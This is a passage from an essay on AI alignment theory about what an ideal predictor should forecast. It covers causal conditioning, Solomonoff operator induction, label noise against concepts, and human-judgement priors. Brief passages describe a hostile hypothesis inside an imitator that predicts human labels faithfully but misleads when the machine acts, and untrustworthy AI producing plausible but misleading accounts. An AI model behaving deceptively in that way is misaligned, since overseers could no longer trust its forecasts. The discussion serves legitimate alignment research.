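Suppose that one writer in 2,000 is called Lukas, and that a quarter of Lukases live in Germany, compared with one in a hundred of all writers. Almost everyone who types the earlier prompt, "Hi I'm Lukas and…", is called Lukas, so p(y | x) makes a German home town about 25 times as likely as it would be for an unknown writer. Under do(x) the writer could be anyone, so in 1,999 cases out of 2,000 someone with another name finds that they have just typed the prompt. A model would have to guess what people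 say when they discover this, which Finnveden thinks would be very strange. Text prediction therefore needs p(y | x), although p(y | do(x)) is enough for labels.

For labels, the difference between the two formulas depends on how photographs reach the labellers. In the wolf example, the confident half of the labellers always say "wolf" and the hesitant half say it 40% of the time. If the firm assigns photographs at random, the photograph is no evidence about the labeller, and both formulas give 0.7. If instead labellers choose their own photographs, and hesitant people choose this one nine times as often as confident people do, the recorded labels are "wolf" only 46% of the time (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4). A labeller picked at random would still say "wolf" with probability 0.7, so a model that learned from the records would answer the counterfactual question incorrectly.

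The direction of causation between photograph and labeller matters. If software inspects each photograph and sends difficult ones to the hesitant labellers, changing the photograph also changes who labels it. Then w is not fixed before the input, and the answer is 0.46 under either reading.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of what goes wrong when a model confuses the two probabilities. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so whenever the expert opens box 1, the prize is there. The model must then choose a box without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 with probability 1/2. If it picks box 1 and treats that choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. The correct probability is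 still 1/2, which the model gets if it treats its choice as an intervention, do(x).

An evaluator who makes up a test photograph is in a similar position, since making it up gives no information about the labeller. Ortega and colleagues add that the recordings alone don't show which calculation is right. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the model's certainty would be justified.

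### Questions and answers in Solomonoff's theory

In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2008) extended his theory to pairs of questions and answers. He called this operator induction. The questions might be descriptions of mushrooms and the answers "edible" or "poisonous". He gave two solutions, which correspond closely to p(y | x) and p(y | do(x)).

The first solution treats each question and its answer as one string and uses a universal distribution over such strings. To forecast the answer to a new question Q, it compares the probabilities of Q paired with each possible answer:

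P(A | Q) = P(Q, A) / Σ P(Q, A′)

where the sum runs over all answers A′. The second takes the questions as given. It considers every program O that turns a question into probabilities for the answers. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−l), where l is its length in bits, and the method multiplies this weight by the probability that the program gave to each past answer:

P(A | Q) ∝ Σ 2^(−l) · O(A₁ | Q₁) · … · O(Aₙ | Qₙ) · O(A | Q)

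A program's weight depends only on how well it predicted the answers. It doesn't lose weight when someone asks an unusual question, as it would under the first solution.

Solomonoff proves a convergence bound for the second solution. Suppose a k-bit program μ gives the true probabilities of the answers. Then the expected sum of the squared differences between the forecast and true probabilities, taken over every symbol of every answer, is less than k ln 2. For k = 100 the limit is about 69, so the expected number of answers on which the forecast for "wolf" is wrong by 0.3 or more is at most about 770. The bound holds whatever the questions are, because k counts only the bits in the rule that connects answers to questions.

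Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, explain why this helps. A program that tells black-and-white films from colour films can be short, but a realistic distribution over films would be very complex, and they doubt that "realistic" even has a clear meaning here. A guarantee for the first solution depends on the complexity of this distribution as well as that of the rule. If the rule took 200 bits and the distribution a million, the bound on the total squared error would be thousands of times larger than necessary.

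One could also string the questions and answers together and apply ordinary Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence. The usual convergence theorem then does not apply if the questions come from an uncomputable source. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider a string in which every second bit copies the one before it and the remaining bits are arbitrary. They remark that any child would soon predict the copied bits, but whether Solomonoff's predictor could do so had been an open question for six years.

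Lattimore and colleagues' answer depends on whether the universal mixture's probabilities are rescaled. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that the mixture gives to a next 0 and a next 1 sum to less than 1. If we rescale them to sum to 1, the forecasts for the copied bits converge to certainty, as they do for any computable pattern of this kind, but without rescaling they fail to do so on some strings. Lattimore and colleagues found this surprising, because rescaling had made no difference to other results in the field. Their proof relied on an unpublished theorem and gave no rate of convergence.

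Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that for a general pattern with a k-bit program, the sum of the squared errors is finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially, roughly quadrupling with each extra bit. For a classifier that must run within a fixed time limit, the bound grows roughly as k³, apart from logarithmic factors. The sum of the unsquared errors can exceed any fixed amount, even if the correct label is always 0. If the predictor instead takes the inputs as given, as in Solomonoff's second solution, its total error for a deterministic classifier is at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Taking the inputs as given therefore gives a strictly better guarantee than predicting them along with the labels.

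Solomonoff raises a worry about his own theorem. If we ask a system about algebra until it makes few errors, and then start asking about linguistics, the errors should return. He answers that a program able to answer both kinds of question is much longer than one that handles only algebra, so k increases. With k = 100 for algebra and k = 1,000 for both subjects, the limit on the total squared error rises from 69 to 693. The bound still holds, but it leaves room for many new errors on the first questions in a new subject.

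Operator induction also assumes a rule μ that gives fixed probabilities for the answers to every question. With real labellers, someone still has to specify those probabilities for a photograph that nobody has labelled.

### Why bring in branches?

The formula for do(x) contains p(w), the probability of each state of the world in which the labeller might be answering. The input doesn't change these probabilities, so something else must determine them. Finnveden allows either the world itself or the model's uncertainty about it to be held constant.

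A universal prior could supply that uncertainty, but isolating the labeller would not keep simulated agents out of it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a hypothetical case in which people ask a predictor based on a universal prior what a person will conclude after thinking for a year in a sealed room. Although the task does not involve aliens, the predictor may give most of its weight to worlds where aliens have arranged for a copy of the person to say something useful to the aliens. The copies need not be simulations. With many galaxies available, the aliens could build physical planets that look like Earth and use tiny robots to influence the person in the room.

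Branch weights avoid this because they start from a past state of our own world. The extension Finnveden proposes is that even an optimal model should be uncertain about everything that isn't the same in all the branches containing its training data. For labelled data this gives

P(y | D, do(x)) = Σ P(b | D) · p(y | b, do(x))

where b runs over the branches that contain the training data D, and P(b | D) is each branch's share of their total Born weight. In every branch we ask what the labeller would say if shown x, and we average the answers. Finnveden does not write out a formula, and one could also read his proposal with p(y | x), keeping only branches in which someone really does show the labeller x. The two versions nearly agree for ordinary photographs. They disagree when the input itself is very unlikely.

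### The wolf photograph

If the history starts an hour before the photograph appears, the same people are at their desks in nearly every branch. If it starts a week before, illness and shift changes can alter who is working. If it starts a decade before, the firm may have hired entirely different people. The table uses invented figures for the share of the weight on branches where the photograph goes to the labeller who actually has it next in the queue. In the remaining branches, a typical labeller says "wolf" with probability 0.7.

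| Start of the history | Weight that keeps the same labeller | Forecast if that labeller is confident | Forecast if that labeller is hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour before | 98% | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| A week before | 50% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| A decade before | about 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A model that sees only the photograph can't know who is next in the queue, so its best forecast is 0.7. Under the one-hour start, it counts as optimal only by luck. The decade start is fairer to such a model and better suited to one that people will use for years, after the current staff have left. The one-hour start suits a firm that wants to know what its next employee will type.

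The training data make it unlikely that the replacement staff ten years later will have habits different enough to move the average far from 0.7. Suppose the data contain a million labels for photographs like this one, and a different staff would say "wolf" 65% of the time instead of 70%. The log-probability of that staff producing the actual labels is lower by about 0.008 bits per label, or 8,000 bits in total, so branches with such a staff lose nearly all their weight. The data still don't determine which labeller will see the next photograph.

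This works only for kinds of photograph that are common in the data. If the data contain no grey animals, a staff from a region with many wolves and a staff from a city might produce the same million labels and then disagree about this photograph. An early start would weight each staff's answer by the chance of hiring that staff, which has little to do with the animal.

The firm could also solve this problem by assigning photographs at random. If a quantum device makes the draw a second before the photograph appears, the branches are spread correctly over labellers even when they start very late. Ordinary software doesn't do this, because it calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. If someone set the seed last week, every branch that starts yesterday has the same sequence of assignments, except where something else has disturbed the queue.

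If the world is held completely fixed until the photograph appears, the label can vary only through chance events before the labeller presses a key. A confident labeller says "wolf" despite these events. For a hesitant labeller, how much the label varies depends on how strongly the brain amplifies tiny disturbances. Albrecht and Phillips argued that nerve signals vary in timing for quantum reasons, but a variation of about a millisecond need not change a decision that takes a second. The ideal forecast for a hesitant labeller could therefore be 0.4, or very close to 0 or 1.

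Finnveden expects the labeller to act somewhat randomly, so he requires the model to return probabilities. Fixing the world may not leave enough randomness to justify probabilities like 0.7. Fixing the model's uncertainty instead does justify them, because the model stays unsure which labeller it is predicting, but this again requires choosing an information set.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Finnveden's main worry about the extension concerns questions that are very unlikely to exist in 2020. His example is a question that contains the correct factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that RSA Laboratories published as a factoring challenge. According to MathWorld, most of the challenge numbers from RSA-704 to RSA-2048 have never been factored. The factoring of RSA-250, which has 250 digits, was announced in early 2020, so a 617-digit number was far out of reach at Finnveden's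 cut-off date.

Under the extended definition, the ideal predictor is uncertain only about what differs between branches. RSA Laboratories chose the two prime factors of its challenge number at random, so a history that starts early enough contains branches with a different number. But if the training data include the number, every remaining branch has the same number, and so the same factors. The ideal predictor must then be certain of the factors, although no person or real model can work them out.

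Although the predictor is certain of the factors, it is predicting a person who doesn't know them. If someone shows a labeller the number and asks for its factors, the labeller says "I don't know" in practically every branch, so the ideal forecast gives that answer a probability close to 1.

The difficulty arises when the question states the factors. We can estimate the chance that someone wrote them down by luck. If the two primes are equally long, each has 1,024 bits. About one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, so there are roughly 2^1,013 such primes. Guessing either factor is enough, since division gives the other, so a single guess succeeds with probability about 2^(−1,012), or 1 in 10^305. If ten billion people each made a billion guesses a second for 20 years, they would make about 2^92 guesses, and their chance of success would still be about 2^(−920).

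Almost any other explanation is more likely. Someone might have discovered a fast factoring method and kept it secret. A copy of the primes might have survived from when RSA Laboratories made the number, although a commenter on *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) recalled that the company had isolated the computers and destroyed their hard drives. All the weights below except the last are invented.

| How the true factors came to be in a question by 2020 | Weight before | Share after seeing the question |
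|---|---|---|
| Someone secretly found a fast method | 2^(−20) | 99.9% |
| A copy of the primes survived | 2^(−30) | 0.1% |
| A single lucky guess | 2^(−1,012) | about 2^(−992) |

Conditioning on the question makes a world with a prior probability of one in a million almost certain. Secret mathematicians are a fairly mild result. If nobody could have found a fast method and no copy survived, the probability would shift to the next most likely explanation, and tampering by outsiders would outweigh even the ten billion guessers if its probability were above 2^(−920). Finnveden is unsure whether shifts like this would be a problem.

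The shift can change the forecast. Suppose the question gives the two factors and then asks whether anyone can factor large numbers quickly. In ordinary branches, 20% of labellers multiply the factors on a computer, see that they are right, and answer "yes". The others assume a hoax and answer "no". In the branches with a secret method, the discoverers put the question to their own staff, 90% of whom check and answer "yes". Conditioning on the question gives "yes" a probability of about 0.9. With do(x), the branches keep their original weights, and the probability is 0.2.

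So do(x) removes the shift in the weights, but labellers can still draw conclusions from the input. Those who check the multiplication will suspect that somebody has a new method, even in branches where nobody has, and the ideal predictor has to predict this mistake. That seems right for a standard based on people's responses to an input. The drawback appears when a user in some later year types the factors because a new method exists. Under do(x), the predictor ignores the question as evidence about that user's world and keeps predicting the reply of a labeller in an ordinary 2020.

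The do(x) version also does not fix one form of the problem, because it applies to the input but not to the answer, and the predictor forecasts later symbols of the answer from earlier ones. Suppose each labeller has to type any 309-digit number. One labeller in 2^20 secretly knows a factor of RSA-2048 and types that, while the rest type random digits, each of which matches the factor with probability 1/10. Every matching digit then multiplies the odds that the labeller knows the factor by ten. The odds are about even after six matches and about a million to one after twelve. The ideal predictor then forecasts the remaining digits with near certainty, while a real model, which can't recognise the factor, loses 3.32 bits on each one.

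The real model loses about 1,000 bits more than the ideal predictor in this case. The case occurs only once in about a million labellers, so the average excess is about 0.001 bits per labeller, which hardly matters in practice. But the excess means that no model people could build would be exactly optimal, and Hubinger's definition covers only exactly optimal models.

### Drawing the labels again

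Researchers can repeat the labelling of a dataset, although they can't return to an earlier point in the branch. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs and labels, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, even though they had tried to match the difficulty of the old ones.

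To match it, they used the share of online workers who agreed that a photograph showed what its label said. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed that this share is too noisy to match on directly. Suppose that workers agree with the label 80% of the time for a typical photograph in one pool and 50% of the time in another, and we pick a photograph from each on which seven of ten workers agreed. That 70% is probably too low for the first photograph and too high for the second. If agreement rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2 in the first pool and 2 and 2 in the second, we would expect 75% and 64% of a much larger group of workers to agree, so the second photograph is probably more ambiguous.

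After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues explained all but about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop. Most of the apparent change therefore came from how the replication measured agreement. Even without the bias, the experiment would not have isolated p(y | do(x)), because it replaced the photographs as well as the labellers.

The CIFAR-10H dataset comes closer, since it keeps the pictures and redraws only the labels. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected more than 500,000 judgements, about 50 per picture, on the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Models trained on the spread of answers did better on unfamiliar pictures than models trained on a single label for each picture. Fifty answers still leave some doubt about the spread. If 35 of 50 people say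 "wolf", the estimated share is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.065.

More recently, researchers have considered whose answers a model should predict. The 2025 edition of Learning With Disagreements, a shared task covering irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference in text, scored systems on predicting two targets, the spread of judgements in the whole group of labellers and each labeller's own judgement. For the wolf photograph, the first target is 0.7 and the second is 1 or 0.4, depending on the labeller. Either target may also depend on how the labels were collected, as the 2026 study of emotion labels suggested.

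All these experiments sample many people in one world, whereas the branch definition samples many worlds that may each have one labeller. The two spreads agree if each person's share of the sample matches their chance of being the labeller across branches. Random assignment makes this plausible for a given staff. If the history starts a decade earlier, the sample would have to include people the firm might have hired but didn't, and relabelling with the present staff can't supply their answers.

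A system can also turn some counterfactual questions into real ones by asking people while it is in use. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of a person and asks the person for help when the models disagree. If one model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator can use the lower probability for each label. It then outputs "wolf" with probability 0.6 and "dog" with probability 0.3, and asks the person in the remaining 10% of cases. The requests quickly become rarer if the imitator gave the true model of the person some weight at the start.

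A commenter there pointed out that "the user takes action a" and "the AI takes action a" are different physical events. A hostile hypothesis inside the imitator might exploit the difference by correctly predicting every label a person types but giving a false forecast whenever the machine answers instead.

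## Should the target be the labels people give or the concept they mean?

A predictor can match the labels people type and still be wrong about what is in the photographs. Suppose labellers call huskies wolves 90% of the time. The ideal predictor of their labels gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for a husky and loses 0.47 bits on average. A forecaster who knows that huskies are dogs and gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 loses 5.98 bits on average. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 90% rate. Asking what the labeller would have said doesn't help either, because the answer would usually be "wolf".

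In the comments on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Rohin Shah raised an extreme version of this problem. He asked whether the loss function is still outer aligned at optimum if an image classifier is trained on labels that swap cats and dogs, or on labels that call people gorillas. Shah thinks the term means very little if the answer is yes in both cases, but that if the answer is no, ordinary labels fail too, because someone could always improve their categories. Finnveden replied that he would call the bad classifier aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy with the view that the term doesn't apply to it at all. If we accept his answer, a loss function can be outer aligned even when its labels are wrong, so we have to decide separately whether to aim at the labels or the concept.

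People often learn the concept a labeller means, even when some of the labels are wrong. In an informal forum note, one AI safety writer observes that a person can learn what a dog is from someone else's examples without repeating that person's mistakes, whereas Solomonoff's predictor would reproduce most of them. The writer thinks this problem affects almost every method that trains AI systems on human feedback, and suggests several remedies. The most concrete is to penalise long programs more heavily than Solomonoff did.

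### A heavier penalty for length

Suppose researchers have 10,000 yes-or-no labels for whether a photograph shows a dog. A 200-bit program captures the true concept. The labellers apply the concept correctly to 95% of the photographs and make systematic mistakes on the other 5%, and it takes another 1,000 bits to describe these mistakes. (The numbers are invented.) We compare three programs:

- The concept plus random noise takes 200 bits, ignoring the few bits needed to state the error rate. It gives each label a 5% chance of being wrong, so it loses 0.286 bits per label, or 2,864 bits in total.
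- The concept plus the mistakes takes 1,200 bits and predicts every label, so it loses nothing.
- Guessing takes almost no program but loses one bit per label, or 10,000 bits.

Ordinary induction adds each program's length to its misfit, which is its total log loss on the labels. The program with the lowest sum gets the most weight. The sum is 3,064 bits for the concept plus noise and 1,200 bits for the program that includes the mistakes, so ordinary induction learns the mistakes.

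Under the proposal, program length counts k times:

cost = k × length + misfit

| k | Concept plus noise | Concept plus mistakes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,064 | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3,264 | 2,400 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 4,864 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 12,864 | 60,000 | 10,000 |

The concept beats the program with the mistakes if 200k + 2,864 < 1,200k, which means k is above about 2.9. It beats guessing if 200k + 2,864 < 10,000, which means k is below about 36. Between these values, the predictor learns the concept and treats the mistakes as noise.

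The range moves with the amount of data, because misfit grows with the number of labels and program length doesn't.

| Number of labels | Values of k for which the concept wins |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.29 to 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 to 36 |
| 100,000 | 29 to 357 |
| 1,000,000 | 286 to 3,568 |

With 1,000 labels, even ordinary induction picks the concept, and it switches to predicting the labeling mistakes only after about 3,500. With k = 10, it switches after about 35,000. Any fixed penalty eventually fails, so the penalty has to grow with the dataset. The writer accepts this and notes that in Bayesian terms it means choosing a stronger prior when there is more data. This is odd, since a prior is supposed to express beliefs held before seeing the data.

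Dividing k × length + misfit by k gives length + misfit/k, so counting length ten times is equivalent to counting each label as a tenth of a label. In this example, the proposal selects the concept when the labels count as between 280 and 3,500 ordinary ones. It therefore works by keeping the evidence too weak to justify describing the mistakes in the labels. Keeping only 1,000 of the labels would usually lead to the same choice.

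The example also favors the proposal, which works worst when mistakes are common and have simple explanations. In the example, the mistakes take five times as many bits to describe as the concept. Suppose instead that a 50-bit rule, "call huskies wolves, not dogs", accounts for 300 of the 500 mistakes. A program that adds only this rule to the concept takes 250 bits and has a misfit of 1,414. The concept alone is now selected only if k is between 29 and 36. If the rule accounts for all 500 mistakes, k would have to be above 57 to exclude it, but guessing scores better than the concept once k is above 36, so no penalty selects the concept.

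A heavy penalty can also remove true exceptions. Suppose the simple rule "birds are feathered animals that fly" takes 200 bits, and penguins, ostriches and other exceptions appear in 5% of the photographs and take 1,000 bits to describe. By the same arithmetic as before, the predictor with k = 10 treats the correct labels for penguins as noise.

### Can a short program avoid the penalty?

A commenter replied that a hypothesis could avoid a steeper penalty by itself being a universal mixture that uses the ordinary penalty. Suppose the photographs and labels form one long string, and a 100-bit program describes such a mixture. By the dominance inequality, the mixture loses at most 1,200 bits more on the labels than the program that predicts them all, so its misfit is at most 1,200 bits if we ignore the loss on the photographs. With k = 10, its total is at most 10 × 100 + 1,200 = 2,200 bits,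 compared with 4,864 for the concept plus noise.

No value of k changes this result, because the mixture has a shorter program than the concept and fits the labels better. The heavier penalty applies only to the mixture's 100-bit program. The 1,200 bits that describe the concept and the mistakes count as misfit, which is penalized at the ordinary rate. After enough labels, the mixture predicts the mistakes.

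The writer had already noticed this problem for strings, but hoped to avoid it by making each hypothesis a function from a photograph to label probabilities, as in Solomonoff's second method for questions and answers. Any random choices the function makes must be independent for each photograph. This restriction matters because a universal mixture is equivalent to a machine that runs coin flips as its program. In a string, one series of flips produces all the labels, so the flips that spell out the 1,200-bit program need to come up only once. If every photograph has its own flips, the same program would have to come up again for each one, with a probability of 2^(−1,200) each time, so it would have practically no influence on the forecasts. The mixture would barely improve on guessing, with a loss of about 11,000 bits at k = 10, and the concept would again do better.

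This is a good answer to the commenter's hypothesis, but it doesn't show that every other hypothesis would fail. The writer had not found a proof and described the example as somewhat cherry-picked. The writer also thought a steeper penalty was very unlikely to be close to a full solution, and hoped only that it would work in some simple cases.

### Patterns and mistakes

The commenter added that algorithmic statistics studies this sort of question. The field uses program lengths to divide the information in data into a model, which captures the regularities, and the remaining noise. One way is to plot the smallest misfit any program can achieve against the maximum program length.

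In the dog example, if a partial description of the mistakes is useless, the curve starts at about 10,000 bits of misfit, falls to 2,864 at 200 bits of program, and reaches zero at 1,200. The first 200 bits of program each save about 36 bits of misfit, and the next 1,000 save about 2.9 each. These two rates are the ends of the range for k. The writer suggests looking for the point where the rate changes, which would identify the concept without choosing k in advance. For a string, the writer expects each additional bit of program to save only about one bit of misfit, so the curve would have no such point.

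A standard criterion in algorithmic statistics chooses the shortest model for which length plus misfit is about as small as possible. Here it selects the program that includes the mistakes, because that program's total is 1,200 bits and the concept's is 3,064. If the mistakes had no pattern, a program would need about 2,860 bits to list which 500 of the 10,000 labels were wrong. Learning them would then save almost nothing compared with treating them as noise, so the criterion would select the concept. The criterion separates patterns from noise, so it treats systematic mistakes as something to learn. An evaluator who wants to discount them needs information about the labellers or the subject that the labels don't provide.

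### Learning what a concept is for

A concept's use can provide some of this information. For example, someone who has learned the concept of a chair can ask whether an object is comfortable to sit on, or whether people would use it when working or dining. They can therefore disagree with the person who taught them the word. The question "is this a chair?" differs from "would my teacher call this a chair?" and is much closer to "should my teacher call this a chair?"

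Rules that connect concepts also help a learner work out which concept a teacher means. If a teacher points to a rabbit and says "one", then points to some chickens and says "two", a child might conclude that the words mean "rabbit" and "chicken". Knowing that one plus one is two excludes this reading, since a rabbit and another rabbit do not make a chicken. Rules can also expose a teacher's mistakes. Suppose a labeller says that stone A is heavier than B, B is heavier than C, and C is heavier than A. An ideal predictor of labels forecasts all three answers, but a learner who knows how weight works can tell that at least one is wrong without weighing the stones.

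Kaarel, who writes about AI alignment, applies the same distinction to arithmetic and probability. When we calculate 2 + 2, we are trying to find the sum, not to predict what we would conclude. If an event's probability were just the odds at which someone would bet on it, that person could change the probability by changing the bet.

The note also mentions integrals, which mathematicians used successfully for about two centuries before anyone defined them rigorously. The writer's explanation is that mathematicians assumed an object with certain properties, and exactly one object turned out to have them. But the writer doesn't know how they identified the right properties, which a method for learning concepts would also have to do. Some concepts may also lack an independent test. A DNA test can show that a labeller was wrong about a husky, but it is less clear what could show that most people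 are wrong about whether a remark is rude.

### How people would generalise

Finnveden's second proposal uses human judgement to define the true distribution, so correct generalisation is the way people would generalise if they became very good at predicting the training text. People already have background knowledge that a universal prior lacks, including knowledge of how labellers go wrong. But people who were very good at predicting labels would predict the mistakes too, so the proposal alone doesn't select the concept over the labels. Its advantage is that these people would know the difference between the two, so an evaluator could ask them what the animal is instead of what label it would get.

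Finnveden objects that we want to know whether systems remain aligned when they far surpass human ability. Suppose a faint texture in medical scans predicts cancer, but no doctor would think to look for it. A standard based on how doctors generalise might then count a forecast that uses the texture as an error, even though it is more accurate. He suggests combining human judgement with greater ability through something like Paul Christiano's "Learning the prior".

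Christiano's idea is to search for a written account, z, of the background facts and assumptions that best explain the data. People judge how plausible the account is and how probable it makes each known answer. The search looks for the account with the highest score:

log₂ P(z) + Σ log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where both probabilities are human judgements, and the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and their answers yᵢ. People then use the best account to forecast answers to new inputs, and a model learns to imitate their forecasts. This is ordinary induction with human judgements of plausibility in place of program length.

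Suppose two accounts fit the labels equally well. In one, labellers know what wolves are but mistake huskies for them. In the other, "wolf" means any grey dog-like animal photographed in snow. On some universal machine, the second account might be ten bits shorter and so get 1,024 times the weight. People who thought the first account a million times more plausible would give it an advantage of about 20 bits, whatever the machine. The first account also separates the label from the animal, so people can use it to predict either what labellers will say or what the animal is.

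The difficulty is that an account of everything relevant to internet text would be too long for anyone to read, so people would need AI systems to write it and help them judge it. An untrustworthy system could produce an account that seemed plausible but led to bad forecasts. Finnveden thinks some variant of the method could be good, but that becoming confident in it would require solving many alignment problems first. He also notes that the people would have to assume they were not living in a simulation.

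Until someone specifies the training, the proposal gives a family of distributions, much as the universal prior gives one for each machine. What people would conclude after years of practice depends on who they are, how they practise and who helps them, so two training programs might produce people who predicted the existing text equally well but disagreed about a new prompt. A defender could reply that a definition can be useful even if nobody can apply it, as when the branch definition refers to laws of physics that nobody knows. This reply is weaker for human judgement, because the laws of physics are the same whether or not anyone discovers them, whereas people's conclusions would vary with their training.

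The commenter who doubted that prediction is a well-defined problem still considered this the only feasible option of Finnveden's three, because people could notice when their forecasts were becoming self-fulfilling and refuse to take part. In the earlier market example, a person could announce the accurate forecast, or none, instead of the exaggerated one with the lowest log loss. This is an advantage, but the person would accept a higher loss than necessary. The standard would then include people's views about which effects of a forecast are acceptable, as well as their skill at prediction.

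### What people write and what happens

The gap between labels and concepts also exists for ordinary text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that collects a language model's training data to a camera. The model learns to predict what this camera records. In an example the paper takes from earlier work, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the recording looks the same as if nothing had happened. We can ask the model what is likely given that the camera shows a diamond, but not what is likely given that a diamond is in the vault.

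Even when writers are honest, text can be a poor guide to how common things are. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 bananas are yellow and 50 are green, and that writers mention the color of 1% of the yellow ones and half of the green ones. Green bananas then account for 72% of the color mentions but only 5% of the bananas. An ideal predictor of this text would give "green" a probability of 0.72 when a writer is about to name a banana's color.

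Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions that people may want from a language model. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but 75% of written reports about it say "heads" because writers prefer that word. The completion distribution describes what people write, so it gives heads a probability of 0.75. The event distribution describes the coin and gives heads a probability of 0.6. The response distribution describes the answers of someone trying to guess correctly. It gives heads a probability of 1, because always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, while guessing heads on a random 60% of flips is right only 52% of the time.

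The completion and event distributions match if writers see the outcome and always report it faithfully. They can differ if writers omit what seems obvious, deceive their readers or make mistakes. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often confuse these distributions, for example by treating the probability that a model will produce an answer as its confidence that the answer is correct.

They make a similar criticism of work that treats the share of labellers who choose an answer as the probability that it is correct. Suppose ten labellers judge a photograph independently, each is right 70% of the time, and wolves and dogs are equally common. If seven say "wolf" and three say "dog", the odds of a wolf are (0.7/0.3)^4, or about 30 to 1, so the probability is 0.97. If 70 of 100 say "wolf", the answer is practically certain. But if the animal is a husky that labellers tend to mistake for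 a wolf, asking more of them won't correct the error. So the same 70% share can correspond to very different probabilities of being right, depending on whether the labellers' errors are independent.

Reproducing the spread of human opinion can also produce false answers. Wagner and Abend use survey results from American adults, in which about 80% say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that samples its answers from this distribution would answer that the Earth is flat in about one conversation in ten, perhaps with complete confidence. This would be useful for simulating a random member of the public, but not for finding out the shape of the Earth. A model could instead answer that the Earth is round and report how many people disagree.

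Wagner and Abend favor asking the model to state the probabilities of events explicitly. A model that has learned from biased reports could in principle correct for the bias, just as a person can know that most bananas are yellow despite seldom reading it. In practice, the stated probabilities may not sum to 1, and language models are sensitive to details such as the order of the options. Wagner and Abend's analysis also assumes a lasting distribution of text for training to capture, which they admit is probably an oversimplification because language keeps changing.
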